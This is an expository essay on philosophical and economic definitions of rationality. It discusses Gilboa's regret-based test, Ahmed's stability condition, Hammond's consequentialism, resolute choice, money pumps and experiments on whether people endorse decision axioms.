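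Gilboa and Schmeidler treat weakness of will similarly. Suppose a woman decides to skip dessert, cannot resist it and is embarrassed afterwards. They suggest that her irrationality may lie in her plan, or in her prediction that she would keep to it. If she had known she could not refuse dessert, she could have planned to eat it and would have had nothing to regret. This is lenient towards a kind of failure that Scanlon counted among the clearest cases of irrationality. It is plausible only if she really could not have refused. Rizzo and Whitman (2018), in *Rationality as a Process*, quote the economist Wicksteed's example of people who lie awake cold for half the night with a blanket within reach. They would fetch it if the night became cold enough, which suggests that they could have fetched it earlier.

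Gilboa and Schmeidler also explain why they don't define rationality by choices alone. If rationality meant satisfying Savage's axioms, anyone could achieve it by picking any probabilities and utilities and then maximising expected utility. Yet few people would call it rational to pick probabilities at random. This is a good objection to judging people by coherence alone, but it also partly applies to Gilboa and Schmeidler's own test, because someone who picked his probabilities at random, and saw nothing wrong with that after a full explanation, would pass.

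The test also requires a conversation with the agent being judged. Gilboa and Schmeidler consider it meaningless to ask whether bees are rational, and Gilboa adds that organisations and computer programs may be hard to judge. A test based only on choices would avoid this difficulty. One example is Arif Ahmed's condition that an agent's choices never lead to an outcome it would not have chosen at the start.

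### Theories that survive their own publication

Gilboa (1991) proposed an earlier version of the idea in *Rationality and Ascriptive Science*, defining rational behaviour as behaviour that people would not change once they became aware of its analysis. He also defined an *ascriptive* theory as one that describes what people do and remains true even when all of them know the theory.

If a psychologist reports that shoppers prefer beef labelled "90% lean" to identical beef labelled "10% fat", readers who feel foolish will start converting one label into the other, and the report will no longer be true of them. Gilboa and Schmeidler call a descriptive theory of irrational choice a self-refuting prophecy. A report that shoppers prefer lean beef to fatty beef would stay true after publication, because its readers would see no mistake to correct.

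But publication can also change behaviour that was rational. If a newspaper reports that a certain road is empty at eight in the morning, drivers will fill it. They were not irrational to avoid the road before; they changed their behaviour because they learned a new fact. This is why the later definition excludes additional information. Others might change their behaviour out of contrariness. Gilboa discusses an "impossibility theorem" that he credits to Dostoyevsky, presumably the idea in *Notes from Underground* that a man would defy any theory of his behaviour to prove that he was free. Such a man would act differently without regretting anything he had done, so a test based on regret handles his case better than one based only on changed behaviour.

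### Teaching people or changing the theory

Gilboa recalls that the psychologist Amos Tversky used to say, "Give me an axiom and I'll design the experiment that refutes it." Decision theorists can respond to such experiments by changing their theories to fit what people do, or by teaching people the existing theories. Gilboa wants theorists to be able to use his definition to choose between these responses.

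If people wish they had chosen differently once they understand the theory, teaching it may help them. It would help them more than an accurate model of their mistakes, which others might use to exploit them. But if they don't care, or find the advice impractical, they will probably go on choosing as before. The theory has then failed as advice as well as description, and theorists should change it.

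Gilboa (2014) argues in *Rationality and the Bayesian Paradigm* that rationality does not imply Bayesianism, which in its strongest form requires a definite probability for everything a person is uncertain about. Gilboa thinks most people who misapply Bayes' theorem, or whose choices change when the same options are reworded, can be convinced that they went wrong. He is more sympathetic to people who refuse to give an exact probability when they have little evidence.

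Which axioms matter most also becomes an empirical question. Theorists usually regard transitivity as more fundamental than independence, but Gilboa says they should find out whether this is true by gathering evidence instead of theorizing. The answer may depend on people's education, profession or culture.

This is a sensible way to decide what to teach, though regret is an imperfect guide to whether teaching will work. Many smokers know the arguments against smoking and regret it, but keep smoking. People who feel no regret today may also change their minds later. Rizzo and Whitman stress how much work it takes to find and remove inconsistencies. A person with only twenty beliefs would have to check 190 pairs and then 1,140 groups of three, and after finding a conflict she would still have to choose what to revise. She may therefore be asked for a verdict while she is still working out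 what she wants. Gilboa's test doesn't specify how long to wait before asking her.

### People who do not follow the explanation

Gilboa himself raises the most awkward case. Two people, here called Ruth and Ben, make the Allais choices, and a decision theorist explains the independence axiom to them. Ruth understands it and wants to change her choice, but Ben doesn't understand it at all. The theorist concludes that Ruth was irrational and Ben was rational.

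Gilboa accepts this result. He says that rationality is only a term that helps theorists and decision-makers talk to each other, not a "medal of honor" for clever people. But the result is a problem even for that purpose, because Ben's blank look shows that the explanation failed, and the theorist still doesn't know whether Ben would reject the axiom if he understood it. With a better teacher, Ben might respond as Ruth did, or he might understand independence and still disagree with it, as Allais did. Gilboa and Schmeidler's original account handles Ben better because it applies only to people who are capable of understanding the analysis. If Ben is not, it doesn't classify him as rational or irrational.

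Victor, by contrast, follows every step about base rates and doesn't change his mind, so he counts as rational by this definition. Gilboa and Schmeidler say that someone whose choices still depend on wording after all their preaching will have to count as rational. They think researchers agree too little for anyone to hope for a single objective definition. This fairly describes the dispute over independence, but is a much weaker reason to call Victor rational.

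The same behaviour can therefore be irrational in one person and rational in another. Savage and Allais could make identical choices, and only Savage's would be irrational. We should expect this under the self-endorsement standard, but it means that when we call a choice irrational, we are describing how the chooser responds to arguments as much as the choice itself.

### The explainer's influence and the ideal self

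Some teachers are more persuasive than others, and people may defer to a famous professor without being convinced. Staras quotes an imagined dialogue by the psychologists Slovic and Tversky, who also tested such arguments in experiments. A defender of Savage says that people need a long education before they will live by the axioms, and his opponent answers, "What you call education, others may call brainwashing." Even if people can be persuaded, the opponent denies that this shows the axiom is right.

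Even an honest explainer has to choose how to present the argument, so the results of a test meant to expose people's sensitivity to wording also depend on the wording the explainer chooses. Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge that an axiom's wording may affect how compelling people find it. More people would probably accept that preferences should never go round in a circle than that they should never go round in a circle with an odd number of steps, even though the first claim is stronger. Gilboa and Schmeidler similarly say that the sure-thing principle is very compelling when a problem comes with a clear list of events and outcomes, and less so when it does not. Savage's table supplied such a list.

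Gilboa and colleagues say they are interested in persuasion by sound arguments, as opposed to "rhetorical ruses or personal style". They suggest thinking of a convinced person as someone who could then convince others. This reduces the effect of authority, because a student who repeats a professor's argument does not have the professor's reputation.

Under this test, a persuasive but mistaken argument can make a choice count as irrational. Suppose a man bets on red at roulette after five reds in a row. A friend tells him that black was due, and he wishes he had bet on black. Other people readily accept the argument too. By the test, betting on red was irrational for him, even though the two bets were equally good. We could avoid this result by saying that the friend's argument is unsound, but that would be a judgement from outside. We could instead explain that past spins don't affect the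 next one and see whether he still regrets his bet. That is closer to the spirit of the definition, but someone would have to decide when he has heard enough.

One proposal is to ask what he would accept if he were ideally informed and intelligent. His ideal self would spot the flaw in the friend's argument, and Ben's would understand independence. But an ideal self who knew everything would also know which lottery ticket would win, and would regret every unlucky bet. To keep bad luck separate from irrationality, we have to give Ben's ideal self better logic, more patience and a perfect memory, but no more facts than Ben has.

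If satisfying the independence axiom is part of what makes Ben's idealized self ideal, he would not choose A and D, but then we have assumed the answer and there is no point in consulting him. If it is not, he might or might not still choose them. Savage and Allais were both far better at mathematics than Ben, and they disagreed about the axiom. It is not obvious that more intelligence would have made them agree.

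Staras reports that the economist Robert Sugden and others make a related complaint about theorists who picture an "inner rational agent" surrounded by a shell of psychological errors. Sugden objects that these theorists never describe how the agent would reason its way to consistent preferences. Anyone who claims to know what an ideal Ben would choose would also have to describe that reasoning. Savage's reasoning included a step where he simply consulted his taste, and two ideal reasoners could differ at that step.

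The repair brings back some fixed rules, because it assumes correct logic and arithmetic whether or not the person accepts them. This is a fairly small concession, and it accounts for the roulette player and Ben. It doesn't help with Victor, who already accepts the arithmetic. To say that an ideal Victor would change his mind, we must already have decided that good reasoners take account of base rates.

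### Objective and subjective rationality

Gilboa and colleagues divide rationality into two kinds. A choice is *objectively rational* if the decision-maker can convince any reasonable person that it is right, and *subjectively rational* if nobody can convince her that it is wrong. The earlier definition corresponds to subjective rationality. Gilboa explained in an interview with Serious Science that a subjectively rational choice need not be what everyone else would choose, as long as the decision-maker can defend it.

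They compare the difference to the one between criminal and civil courts. A criminal court convicts only on proof beyond reasonable doubt, which it often lacks. A civil court has to rule for one side or the other, even on thin evidence. People who need to make decisions are often in the same position as a civil court.

In the mathematical model, the decision-maker knows what she wants, so her utility function u is settled, but her evidence leaves her with a set C of probability assignments instead of a single one. Write E_p for expected utility calculated with the assignment p. For any two options f and g:

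f is objectively at least as good as g if and only if E_p[u(f)] ≥ E_p[u(g)] for every p in C

f is subjectively at least as good as g if and only if min E_p[u(f)] ≥ min E_p[u(g)], taking each minimum over all p in C

The objective formula requires f to do at least as well as g on every assignment she considers possible. The subjective formula compares f's worst expected result with g's, even if these come from different assignments.

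Suppose a person can choose between 40 for sure and a bet that pays 100 if some event happens and nothing otherwise. The evidence shows only that the probability of the event is between 0.3 and 0.6. Assume for simplicity that utility is equal to money, so the bet is worth between 30 and 60. The sure 40 is better if the probability is below 0.4, and the bet is better if it is above 0.4, so neither is objectively at least as good as the other. By the subjective formula, the bet counts as 30, its worst value, so the person takes the 40.

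Changing the sure amount shows where the two formulas differ.

| Sure amount | Objective formula | Subjective formula |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | Bet | Bet |
| 40 | No ranking | Sure amount |
| 55 | No ranking | Sure amount |
| 70 | Sure amount | Sure amount |

Two axioms connect the rankings. *Consistency* requires that if one option is objectively at least as good as another, it is also subjectively at least as good. *Caution* requires that if an uncertain option is not objectively at least as good as a sure one, the sure one is subjectively at least as good. Caution settles the choice between the bet and the 40. Gilboa and colleagues prove that, given some standard conditions on each ranking, these axioms hold exactly when both formulas can use the same utility function and the same set C.

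The objective ranking must satisfy independence, but the subjective ranking need not. By the worst-case rule, the bet is exactly as good as a sure 30. Now suppose that a fair coin decides whether she gets the option she picked or a different bet, which pays 100 if the event does *not* happen. If she picked the original bet, she has an even chance of 100 whether or not the event happens, which is worth 50. If she picked the sure 30, her worst case is 35, which is half of 30 plus half of the other bet's worst value of 40. Mixing both options with the same third option has broken the tie between them. Gilboa and colleagues do not think she has to be embarrassed by this. She treated the options as equal only because she had to decide on too little information, so she need not draw further conclusions from their being equal.

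Neither formula allows a person to choose A and D in the Allais problem. Allais gave exact probabilities, so C contains only one probability assignment, and both formulas reduce to ordinary expected utility. Yet by the informal definition, someone who understands independence and still stands by A and D is subjectively rational. The formula for subjective rationality therefore describes only one kind of subjectively rational person, which is why Gilboa and colleagues present most of their axioms as examples.

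They also concede that Caution is extreme. It would make a person who knew nothing about the probabilities refuse an option that gained 1 in every case but one and lost a tiny fraction in that one. A less cautious person could choose a single probability from the range and maximise expected utility. If she chose 0.45, she would value the original bet at 45 and prefer it to the sure 40. Nobody could prove her wrong, since her probability fits the evidence and her way of choosing also satisfies Consistency.

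They acknowledge that even "objective" rationality is ultimately subjective, because someone has to judge who is reasonable and whether such people would be convinced. Gilboa and Schmeidler had already treated objectivity as a matter of degree: a judgement is more objective the more likely people who have not yet considered it are to agree. Five people may look into a well and all guess that it is more than 100 feet deep. If one of them drops a stone and hears the splash three seconds later, she has evidence that would persuade people who were not there.

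On Gilboa and Schmeidler's measure, 2% is a highly objective answer to the question about the disease, and one person like Victor changes that very little. But if most people reasoned as he does, even after seeing the count, 95% would become the more objective answer. We could avoid that result by calling those people unreasonable, but nothing in the measure justifies doing so.

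## A formal test of whether choices defeat the agent's own ends

In *What rationality is*, Ahmed (2020) replaces the conversation that Gilboa's test requires with a condition on choices alone. Under this condition, a person's choices must never lead her to an outcome that she would not have chosen from everything available at the start. In another version of the paper, *Rational choice*, he starts from Gilboa's idea and tries to define exactly which patterns of choice give a person a reason to change that she herself can appreciate.

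### Menus, trees and choice functions

A woman can have dinner at a café or a deli. The café serves egg, ham and tuna sandwiches. The deli serves ham sandwiches, tuna sandwiches and salad. She picks a place and then orders one thing.

In Ahmed's terms, a *menu* is a set of outcomes from which she takes one. A *decision tree* is a choice whose options may be outcomes or further choices, and each point where she chooses is a *node*. Her tree for the evening is

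T = {{egg, ham, tuna}, {ham, salad, tuna}}

A *choice function*, C, gives the options she would be prepared to take at the start of any possible tree. Two more symbols complete the definition:

- T∗ is the set of all the outcomes she could reach in T, here {egg, ham, salad, tuna}.
- C∗(T) is the set of outcomes she might reach by following her own choices through T.

Her choices are rational if and only if

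C∗(T) ⊆ C(T∗) for every tree T.

The sign ⊆ means that everything in the set on the left is in the set on the right. So whatever series of choices she faces, she never ends up with something she would have turned down in a single choice among everything available at the start. Ahmed calls this the stability definition of rationality.

Suppose she picks between the café and the deli at random, always orders tuna at the café and always orders ham at the deli. C∗(T) is then {ham, tuna}. If someone offered her all four dishes at once, she would take ham or salad, so C(T∗) is {ham, salad}. She fails the test because she may end up with tuna, which she would not choose from all four. Neither ignorance nor outside events can explain this, since what she eats depends only on what she chooses.

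### One glass of wine

Ahmed's next example is a man who always takes the larger amount of wine when offered two amounts, but who would take exactly one glass if he could choose any amount. At a party, the host offers him a glass and will offer him a second if he accepts.

If he accepts, he then chooses between one glass and two, and he takes two. If he refuses, he has none. C∗(T) therefore contains "no glasses", "two glasses" or both, while C(T∗) contains only "one glass".

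Ahmed thinks anyone who fails the test must feel the force of an argument like this: you want a certain outcome, only your own choices can stop you from getting it, and they do. The man can see the problem without sharing anyone else's opinion of drinking.

There is also a practical argument. Before the party, the host offers to limit the man to one glass. The limit gives him nothing he could not have had anyway, but if he has foresight, he will accept it as the only way of getting what he wants. He would rather bind himself than rely on his own choices, which suggests that he has reason to be dissatisfied with them. (Seeing this need not cure him. Ahmed accepts that a person can understand that his choices frustrate his ends and still be disposed to make them.)

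Other people may think that someone who passes the test ended up with something bad, but he can reject their criticism because no decision tree would lead him to an outcome he would have refused when choosing from all the available options. Ahmed concludes that stability is the strongest condition that people cannot violate without failing by their own standards.

Unlike Gilboa's test, this one gives sensible results for people like Ben, because it applies to their choices whether or not they can follow an explanation.

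### Cyclic preferences that pass the test

Most theorists think a rational person must satisfy the *contraction condition*, or alpha: if she would choose an option from a menu, she would still choose it when other options are removed. The following table uses desserts in place of Ahmed's letters and keeps his labels, C1, C4 and C5, for three possible choice functions.

| Menu | C1 | C4 | C5 |
|---|---|---|---|
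| Fruit, ice cream, cheese | Fruit or ice cream | Fruit | Fruit |
| Fruit, ice cream | Fruit | Fruit | Fruit or ice cream |
| Fruit, cheese | Cheese | Cheese | Fruit |
| Ice cream, cheese | Ice cream | Ice cream | Ice cream |
| Satisfies alpha | No | No | Yes |
| Passes Ahmed's test | Yes | No | No |

A diner with C1 prefers fruit to ice cream, ice cream to cheese, and cheese to fruit. He also violates alpha, because he would accept ice cream when cheese is on the menu but not when the waiter says the cheese has run out. Ahmed agrees that this is odd but denies that it is irrational.

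To see why, suppose a restaurant has one counter with fruit and cheese and another with ice cream and cheese. At the fruit counter, the diner would take cheese, which he would have rejected from the full menu. He can avoid this by going to the other counter, where he would take ice cream. He can do this however the restaurant divides the desserts, because at least one counter must have ice cream. From any menu that includes ice cream, he takes only fruit or ice cream, and he would have accepted either from the full menu.

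A diner with C4 has the same preferences between pairs, but accepts only fruit when all three desserts are available. At those two counters he gets cheese or ice cream instead, so he fails the test. Whether someone with cyclic preferences passes therefore depends on his choices from larger menus. Satisfying alpha does not guarantee passing either. If one counter has fruit and ice cream and the other has ice cream and cheese, a diner with C5 may end up with ice cream, although he would have accepted only fruit from the full menu.

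Ahmed proves that whether an agent can pass the test depends on its *tastes*, meaning its choices among outcomes. However a menu is divided into smaller menus, which may overlap, there must be at least one smaller menu from which the agent takes only things it would accept from the whole. If some division has no such menu, its smaller menus form a tree in which every branch may lead to something unwanted, so no way of choosing between branches can help. If every division has one, the agent can pass by taking only branches that lead to outcomes it would accept from everything still available.

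In other words, every menu needs a safe option, like the ice cream for C1. As long as the agent keeps a safe option available, it will never end up with something it would have rejected from the full menu.

So Ahmed can criticise some combinations of ends, even though he judges choices only by how well they serve the agent's ends. For example, an agent that chooses the same option from each of several menus must be prepared to choose it when the menus are combined. The man at the party breaks this rule because he takes two glasses over none and two over one, but doesn't take two when he can have none, one or two. Ahmed does not ask whether an agent has reasons for its tastes, so even someone who is consistently indifferent to pain on Tuesdays could pass the test.

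One advantage of this leniency is that Ahmed doesn't have to call people irrational for choosing whatever is morally permissible. Suppose a building is about to collapse on two children, and a passer-by can save one or both only by letting it crush her arms. Many people think that she may do nothing or save both, but may not save only one. If only one child were in danger, she could permissibly save the child or do nothing. Someone who followed these judgements would accept both doing nothing and saving one child when those were the only options, but would reject saving only one when she could also save both. This violates a standard condition on rational choice, called beta, which requires that if two options are both acceptable on a small menu, then either both or neither are acceptable on a larger menu that includes everything on the small one. The judgements nevertheless pass Ahmed's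 test.

### A money pump at one cent a trade

The traditional argument against cyclic preferences is that they leave a person open to a *money pump*, a series of trades in which she loses money and gets nothing in return. Ahmed examines a version devised by the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz.

Alice prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to cherries, and cherries to an apple. She starts with an apple. On each of three mornings, a trader offers to exchange an apple for cherries, cherries for a banana, or a banana for an apple, and charges one cent. She knows about all three offers in advance, cares only about what she has at the end, and doesn't let a few cents affect her preferences between fruits. The result depends on how many trades she accepts:

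| Trades accepted | Final result |
|---|---|
| 0 | Apple |
| 1 | Cherries, 1 cent poorer |
| 2 | Banana, 2 cents poorer |
| 3 | Apple, 3 cents poorer |

Suppose she reasons backwards from the last morning. She will trade whatever fruit she has then for the one she prefers to it. So if she trades on the second morning, she will end up one row further down the table than if she refuses, and she prefers each row to the one above it. The same is true on the first morning. She therefore accepts all three trades and ends up with her original apple and three cents less.

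Ahmed makes two changes to this argument. First, he thinks Alice has a reason to object to her outcome only if she would not have chosen it from the full list. It isn't enough that she prefers another available outcome, because with cyclic preferences that may be true of every outcome. Second, her preferences among fruits lead to the loss only if she reasons backwards, comparing just what she would get by trading with what she would get by refusing.

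She could reason differently. Suppose she would accept any of the four outcomes except getting the apple back three cents poorer. Trading on the first morning risks that outcome. If she refuses, she cannot make all three trades, so every outcome she can still reach is acceptable. She therefore refuses the first trade, and the money pump fails.

This protects her from the worst outcome, but she might still make the two remaining trades. She would then have a banana and be two cents poorer, although she started with an apple and prefers apples to bananas. Ahmed would say that she has no complaint, because she would have accepted the banana from the full list. By the same reasoning, if she would also have accepted the apple at a loss of three cents, she would have no complaint about the entire pump.

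If a person would accept anything from any menu of three or more outcomes, her tastes pass the test whatever her preferences between pairs. The test therefore cannot show that she is irrational, however much money she loses. That may be the right result if she really doesn't mind, but it makes the test very easy to pass.

### Hammond's stricter requirement

The economist Peter Hammond also uses decision trees to define rationality, but he reaches something much closer to orthodox expected utility theory. Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, takes up Gilboa's idea of regret and applies it to the consequences of choices instead of to axioms. In Ahmed's notation, he requires

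C∗(T) = C(T∗) for every tree T.

The outcomes that the agent's choices can lead to must be exactly those it would accept if offered every possible outcome at once. Two decision trees with the same possible outcomes must therefore produce the same results, however the choices are arranged. Hammond calls this principle *consequentialism*.

Replacing ⊆ with = makes the test much stricter. The diner with C1 would accept fruit or ice cream from the full menu. If one counter has fruit and ice cream and the other has only cheese, he will never get ice cream, because he always takes fruit when offered only fruit and ice cream. He fails by Hammond's standard, even though he gets something he wanted. Hammond proves that his requirement, applied to all finite trees, implies transitivity, independence and a version of the sure-thing principle.

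Hayashi (2008) found something similar for people whose choices depend on the other available options because they anticipate regret. To remain fully consistent as they receive new information and their opportunities change, they cannot let their choices depend on the other options. C1 does depend on them, so Ahmed's test requires less than full consistency.

Ahmed gives an example of a harmless departure from Hammond's requirement. A search committee would be happy to appoint any of three candidates, a, b and c, but the personnel department insists that it eliminate one before choosing between the other two. The committee eliminates c for coming last in the alphabet, then picks a or b at random. This violates Hammond's requirement because the procedure can never appoint c, although c would have been acceptable in a direct choice.

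Candidate c may well complain that this is unfair, but the committee only wanted a suitable person, and it got one. If irrationality means defeating one's own ends, Ahmed is right that the committee has done nothing irrational. A consequentialist who cares only about results also has no reason to mind how someone breaks ties between equally good ones.

In *Consequentialism and Bayesian Rationality in Normal Form Games*, Hammond says his arguments "do not really justify Bayesian rationality". He thinks they show that defenders of other theories must explain how to make a series of choices as well as single ones. Ahmed's account of Alice offers this kind of explanation.

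### The self-torturer

The philosopher Quinn imagined a man who, once a week for 100 weeks, can accept a permanent increase in pain in return for $10,000. Each increase is too small for him to notice. He accepts every time and ends up a millionaire in constant agony.

Number the outcomes from 0 to 100 by how many increases he has accepted. The disaster follows from three facts about his choices:

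- Given only two neighbouring outcomes, he always prefers the higher, since he gets more money and notices no extra pain.
- He accepts the offer every week.
- He would not have chosen outcome 100 from the full range.

The usual view is that his tastes are irrational. If he satisfied alpha and chose an outcome from the full range, he would also have to choose it over the next one up, but he always prefers the next one up. Yet it seems natural to want $10,000 for a pain one cannot feel and also to want to avoid agony.

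Ahmed instead blames the decision to accept every week. That decision looks inevitable if the man reasons backwards like Alice. He knows he will accept in week 100, so accepting in week 99 just moves him up one step, and so on back to the beginning. If he considers everything he could still end up with, he will refuse at some point.

Ahmed gives an example of tastes that would pass the test. Given two outcomes that are not neighbours, the man takes the lower, and given three or more, he accepts any except the highest. These tastes keep him from outcome 100, but they let him stop at 99, with $990,000 and almost as much pain as at 100. He would do better only if he already wanted to stop earlier.

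He must also be flexible about where he stops. Suppose that from the full range he would accept only outcome 15. If he could reach 15 only at a point where 16 was still available, he would take 16, just as the man at the party takes the second glass, and so fail the test. To pass, he must be willing to accept at least two neighbouring outcomes from the full range, so that going one step past the lower one does no harm. Many people probably would be this flexible about pains they cannot tell apart, but Ahmed's solution does not work for a self-torturer with an exact stopping point in mind.

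### Why the choice at the start should matter

The man at the party may not be persuaded by Ahmed's argument. He agrees that he would choose one glass if he could have none, one or two. But he would also choose two if he could have only one or two, and those were his options when the second glass arrived. He has not changed his mind, and both choices express what he wants, so he may ask why his choice from the larger menu should take priority.

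The host's offer of a limit does not settle this, because Ahmed's prediction that the man will accept it depends on a particular kind of foresight. Ahmed defines a *foresighted* agent as one that looks for options that will lead to something it would choose from everything now available. A *sophisticated* agent works out what it would get from each option and chooses among those results. A sophisticated drinker sees that he will have two glasses without the limit and one with it. He prefers two glasses to one, so he turns the limit down, drinks two and has no regrets.

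Ahmed says that if Alice doesn't reason in the sophisticated way, nobody can persuade her that she is making a mistake by her own standards. It seems equally hard to persuade a sophisticated drinker to stop. Most people who say they want only one glass probably mean it as a plan for the evening, and Ahmed's argument should convince them. But he claims it must convince everyone who fails the test, which is true only of people who already care about what they would have chosen at the start.

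There may be no settled fact about what they would have chosen. In *The Locality and Globality of Instrumental Rationality*, Kim describes an experiment in which students compared a job paying $31,500 with 15 days of vacation and one paying $36,500 with 5 days. Most chose the higher salary. Researchers also asked what salary would make a job with 5 days of vacation exactly as good as the first job, and most students named a figure above $36,500, which implies that they preferred the first job. If people construct preferences as they need them, what someone would choose from the full menu may depend on how an experimenter asks.

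Kim argues that nobody can form the judgements needed to be coherent across every possible decision problem, so the basic demand for coherence applies within a single problem. Ahmed's test covers every possible decision tree, so a person can fail it because of a series of choices that she will never face. If we applied the test only to trees that people actually encounter, a man with the same taste in wine would be rational as long as nobody ever offered him one glass at a time.

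### Independence and the resolute chooser

So far the outcome of each tree has depended only on the agent's choices. In an appendix, Ahmed adds events outside the agent's control, and the outcomes become gambles. He applies the same condition: an agent must never end up with a gamble it would not have chosen from all those available at the start. (He also suggests, tentatively, that the test counts against causal decision theory, which evaluates acts by their expected effects.)

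With this extension, the test rules out violations of a principle close to Savage's. The Allais choices show how the proof works. Suppose a woman prefers A to B and D to C. In each of two lotteries, someone draws one of the 100 tickets and tells her whether its number is above 11.

- In the first lottery, tickets 12 to 100 pay $1 million. If the ticket is one of the other eleven, she can take $1 million or gamble on getting $5 million, with nothing if it is ticket 1.
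- In the second lottery, tickets 12 to 100 pay nothing. If the ticket is one of the other eleven, she has the same choice.

At the start, the first lottery offers her A or B and the second offers her C or D, depending on what she would do if she got to choose. She fails the test whatever she would do. If she would take the $1 million, the first lottery gives her A, which she wants, but the second gives her C when she would have chosen D. If she would gamble, the second gives her D, but the first gives her B when she would have chosen A. If she might do either, she may go wrong in both.

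Ahmed finds it odd that his definition requires a principle as contestable as this one but not one as obvious as transitivity. He expects that the definition still won't require transitivity once he adds uncertainty, but he has not proved it.

The proof assumes that once she learns that the ticket is one of the first eleven, she must choose the same way in both lotteries. Ahmed says that the same node appears in both trees, so her choice function must permit the same options there. This assumption is called *separability*. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) explains it as the principle that an agent's choices in a later part of a tree should depend only on facts about that part.

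The philosopher Edward McClennen rejected separability. A *resolute* chooser adopts a plan at the start and carries it out, even if she would choose differently on reaching the same node without the plan. In the first lottery, she plans to take the $1 million, and in the second, she plans to gamble. She sticks to both plans and gets A and D, as she wanted. She never ends up with a gamble she would have rejected at the start, so she meets the aim of Ahmed's test. His definition can't represent her, because a choice function's output doesn't depend on how she reached a node.

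The same problem affects his simpler cases. A resolute man at the party plans to have one glass, has it and refuses the second. On another evening, with no plan, he chooses two glasses over one. The diner with C4 can go to the counter with fruit and cheese and take the fruit, because that was the reason for going there. Any outcome an agent wants from the full menu lies at the end of some path, and a resolute agent can follow it. Without separability, the test no longer rules out any tastes. It can only identify people who fail to make a suitable plan or to carry it out.

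Hammond makes the same assumption more explicitly, saying that an agent who reaches a node in effect faces a fresh decision tree. In the chapter *Consequentialist constructions* (1990), McClennen argues that Hammond's framework is closely related to one based on four conditions, including separability. More generally, McClennen thinks that the usual foundations of rational choice rest on conditions that look plausible but may conflict, and that weakening them leaves the orthodox axioms without their usual support.

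There is a good case for separability. Once the woman knows that her ticket is one of the first eleven, the other tickets cannot affect what she gets. It seems strange to turn down $1 million because of what they would have paid. Hammond also wants agents to be free to revise their plans, since unforeseen options may appear. But this doesn't justify abandoning a plan when everything has happened as expected, and a resolute person could make an exception for surprises.

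According to *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, McClennen argues that a plan can benefit a person both when she makes it and when she carries it out, because coordinating her choices over time saves resources that she values at both times. If the host charged $5 to limit someone to one glass, a resolute guest could stop at one glass and keep the $5. This is a good reason to be resolute when the alternative is paying for restraint, but it less clearly applies to the woman with the lottery ticket, who may have to turn down a certain $1 million that she would now rather have.

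Resolute choice also makes planning harder. An agent who accepts separability can solve a decision tree backwards, finding the best choice at each of the last nodes and then working towards the start. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* points out that this method fails without separability, because the right choice at the end may depend on the whole plan.

Savage had already accepted something like separability when he set aside tickets 12 to 100 as irrelevant, so Ahmed's proof would have given him a reason, by his own standards, to change his choices. But a resolute defender of Allais can follow every step and keep choosing A and D. To call her irrational, Ahmed would need to show that she is wrong to let her plan affect what she does later, and his proof only assumes this.

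## Experiments that show people their own violations

Savage had a stake in the sure-thing principle when he changed his choices to fit it. Since the 1960s, researchers have got people with no such stake to violate an axiom, shown them the violation and let them choose again. This procedure is close to what became Gilboa's test.

### Arguments for Savage and for Allais

Kenneth MacCrimmon published one of the first of these experiments in 1968. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, describe how he gave people decisions likely to produce violations, discussed the violations with them and let them change their choices. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, see this experiment and a later one by MacCrimmon and Larsson as signs that people find transitivity compelling and want to correct violations of it. They also list the weaknesses of such early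 work: small samples, little or no money at stake for participants, and discussions that the experimenter often guided.

In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky had 29 subjects make hypothetical choices like Allais's and then read an argument for choosing the opposite. Those who had violated the sure-thing principle read an argument like Savage's, and those who had followed it read one like Allais's. Few people changed their minds, and violating the principle remained the most common response.

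*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026) reports that Humphrey and Kruse confirmed this finding by modern standards in two studies, from 2024 and 2025. In the first, 147 people chose between lotteries, knowing that one of their choices would determine their pay. They earned €13.05 on average, including €5 for taking part. At first, 60 of them violated the sure-thing principle and 87 followed it. After reading Savage's argument, 32 of the 60 (53%) switched to following the principle. After reading Allais's argument, 33 of the 87 (38%) switched to violating it. After these switches, 61 people violated the principle, one more than before.

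The mix of violations changed, though. At the start, about as many people made Allais's choices as made the reverse ones (gambling in the first problem and playing safe in the second). Afterwards, 50 people made his choices and only 11 made the reverse ones. Half of the 32 people who came round to Savage's principle had started with the reverse choices. So people were much less willing to give up the pattern Allais defended than the reverse pattern, for which Humphrey and Kruse know of no argument.

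This result raises a problem for Gilboa's test. If the 33 people who abandoned the sure-thing principle also regretted their original choices, the test implies that they were irrational to satisfy it. If they had read Savage's argument instead, they would presumably have been content with those choices.

### Choosing rules and then breaking them

Nielsen and Rehbeck wanted people to face a conflict between two of their own decisions without an expert telling them what to think. They recruited 110 subjects, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University. Each earned about $14, of which $7 was for turning up and the rest depended on one decision drawn at random from the experiment's three stages.

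In the first stage, subjects looked at 18 rules, drawn as diagrams in which coloured circles stood for unknown lotteries paying between $0 and $30. For each rule, they decided whether it would determine their choice or they would choose for themselves. If a subject had selected transitivity and it came up for payment, she would choose between A and B, then between B and C. If she took A over B and B over C, the rule would give her A rather than C. If she had turned the rule down, she would choose between A and C herself.

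Six of the rules were axioms. Three of them were transitivity, independence and the contraction condition, which economists often call the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The others were:

- *Dominance*: if one lottery gives at least as good a chance as another of reaching every amount of money, and a better chance of reaching some, choose it.
- *Branch independence*: if two lotteries share a part, replacing it in both with some other shared part should not change which one you choose. Allais's A and D violate this directly.
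- *Consistency*: if you choose one lottery over another, choose it again when the same question comes up later.

Another six were *control axioms*, each the opposite of a real axiom. The control for transitivity, for example, gives C rather than A to anyone who prefers A to B and B to C. Nielsen and Rehbeck included them to find out whether people would select any rule they were shown, either to please the experimenter or to avoid making a decision. The last six rules were meaningless and made the pairs of axioms and controls harder to spot.

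On average, about 85% of subjects selected each real axiom and about 10% selected each control. Sixty percent of subjects selected all six real axioms.

In the second stage, subjects answered 33 questions about actual lotteries. Nielsen and Rehbeck had modelled the questions on earlier experiments that produced many violations. One question offered a 40% chance of $6 or a 20% chance of $10. Another offered the same two lotteries plus a 20% chance of $7. The $7 lottery is plainly worse than the $10 lottery and can make the $10 lottery look more attractive. Anyone who takes the $10 lottery from the three but the $6 lottery from the two violates the contraction condition.

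Selecting an axiom did not help people follow it. They violated the axioms they had selected in 30% of tests and those they had turned down in 24%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

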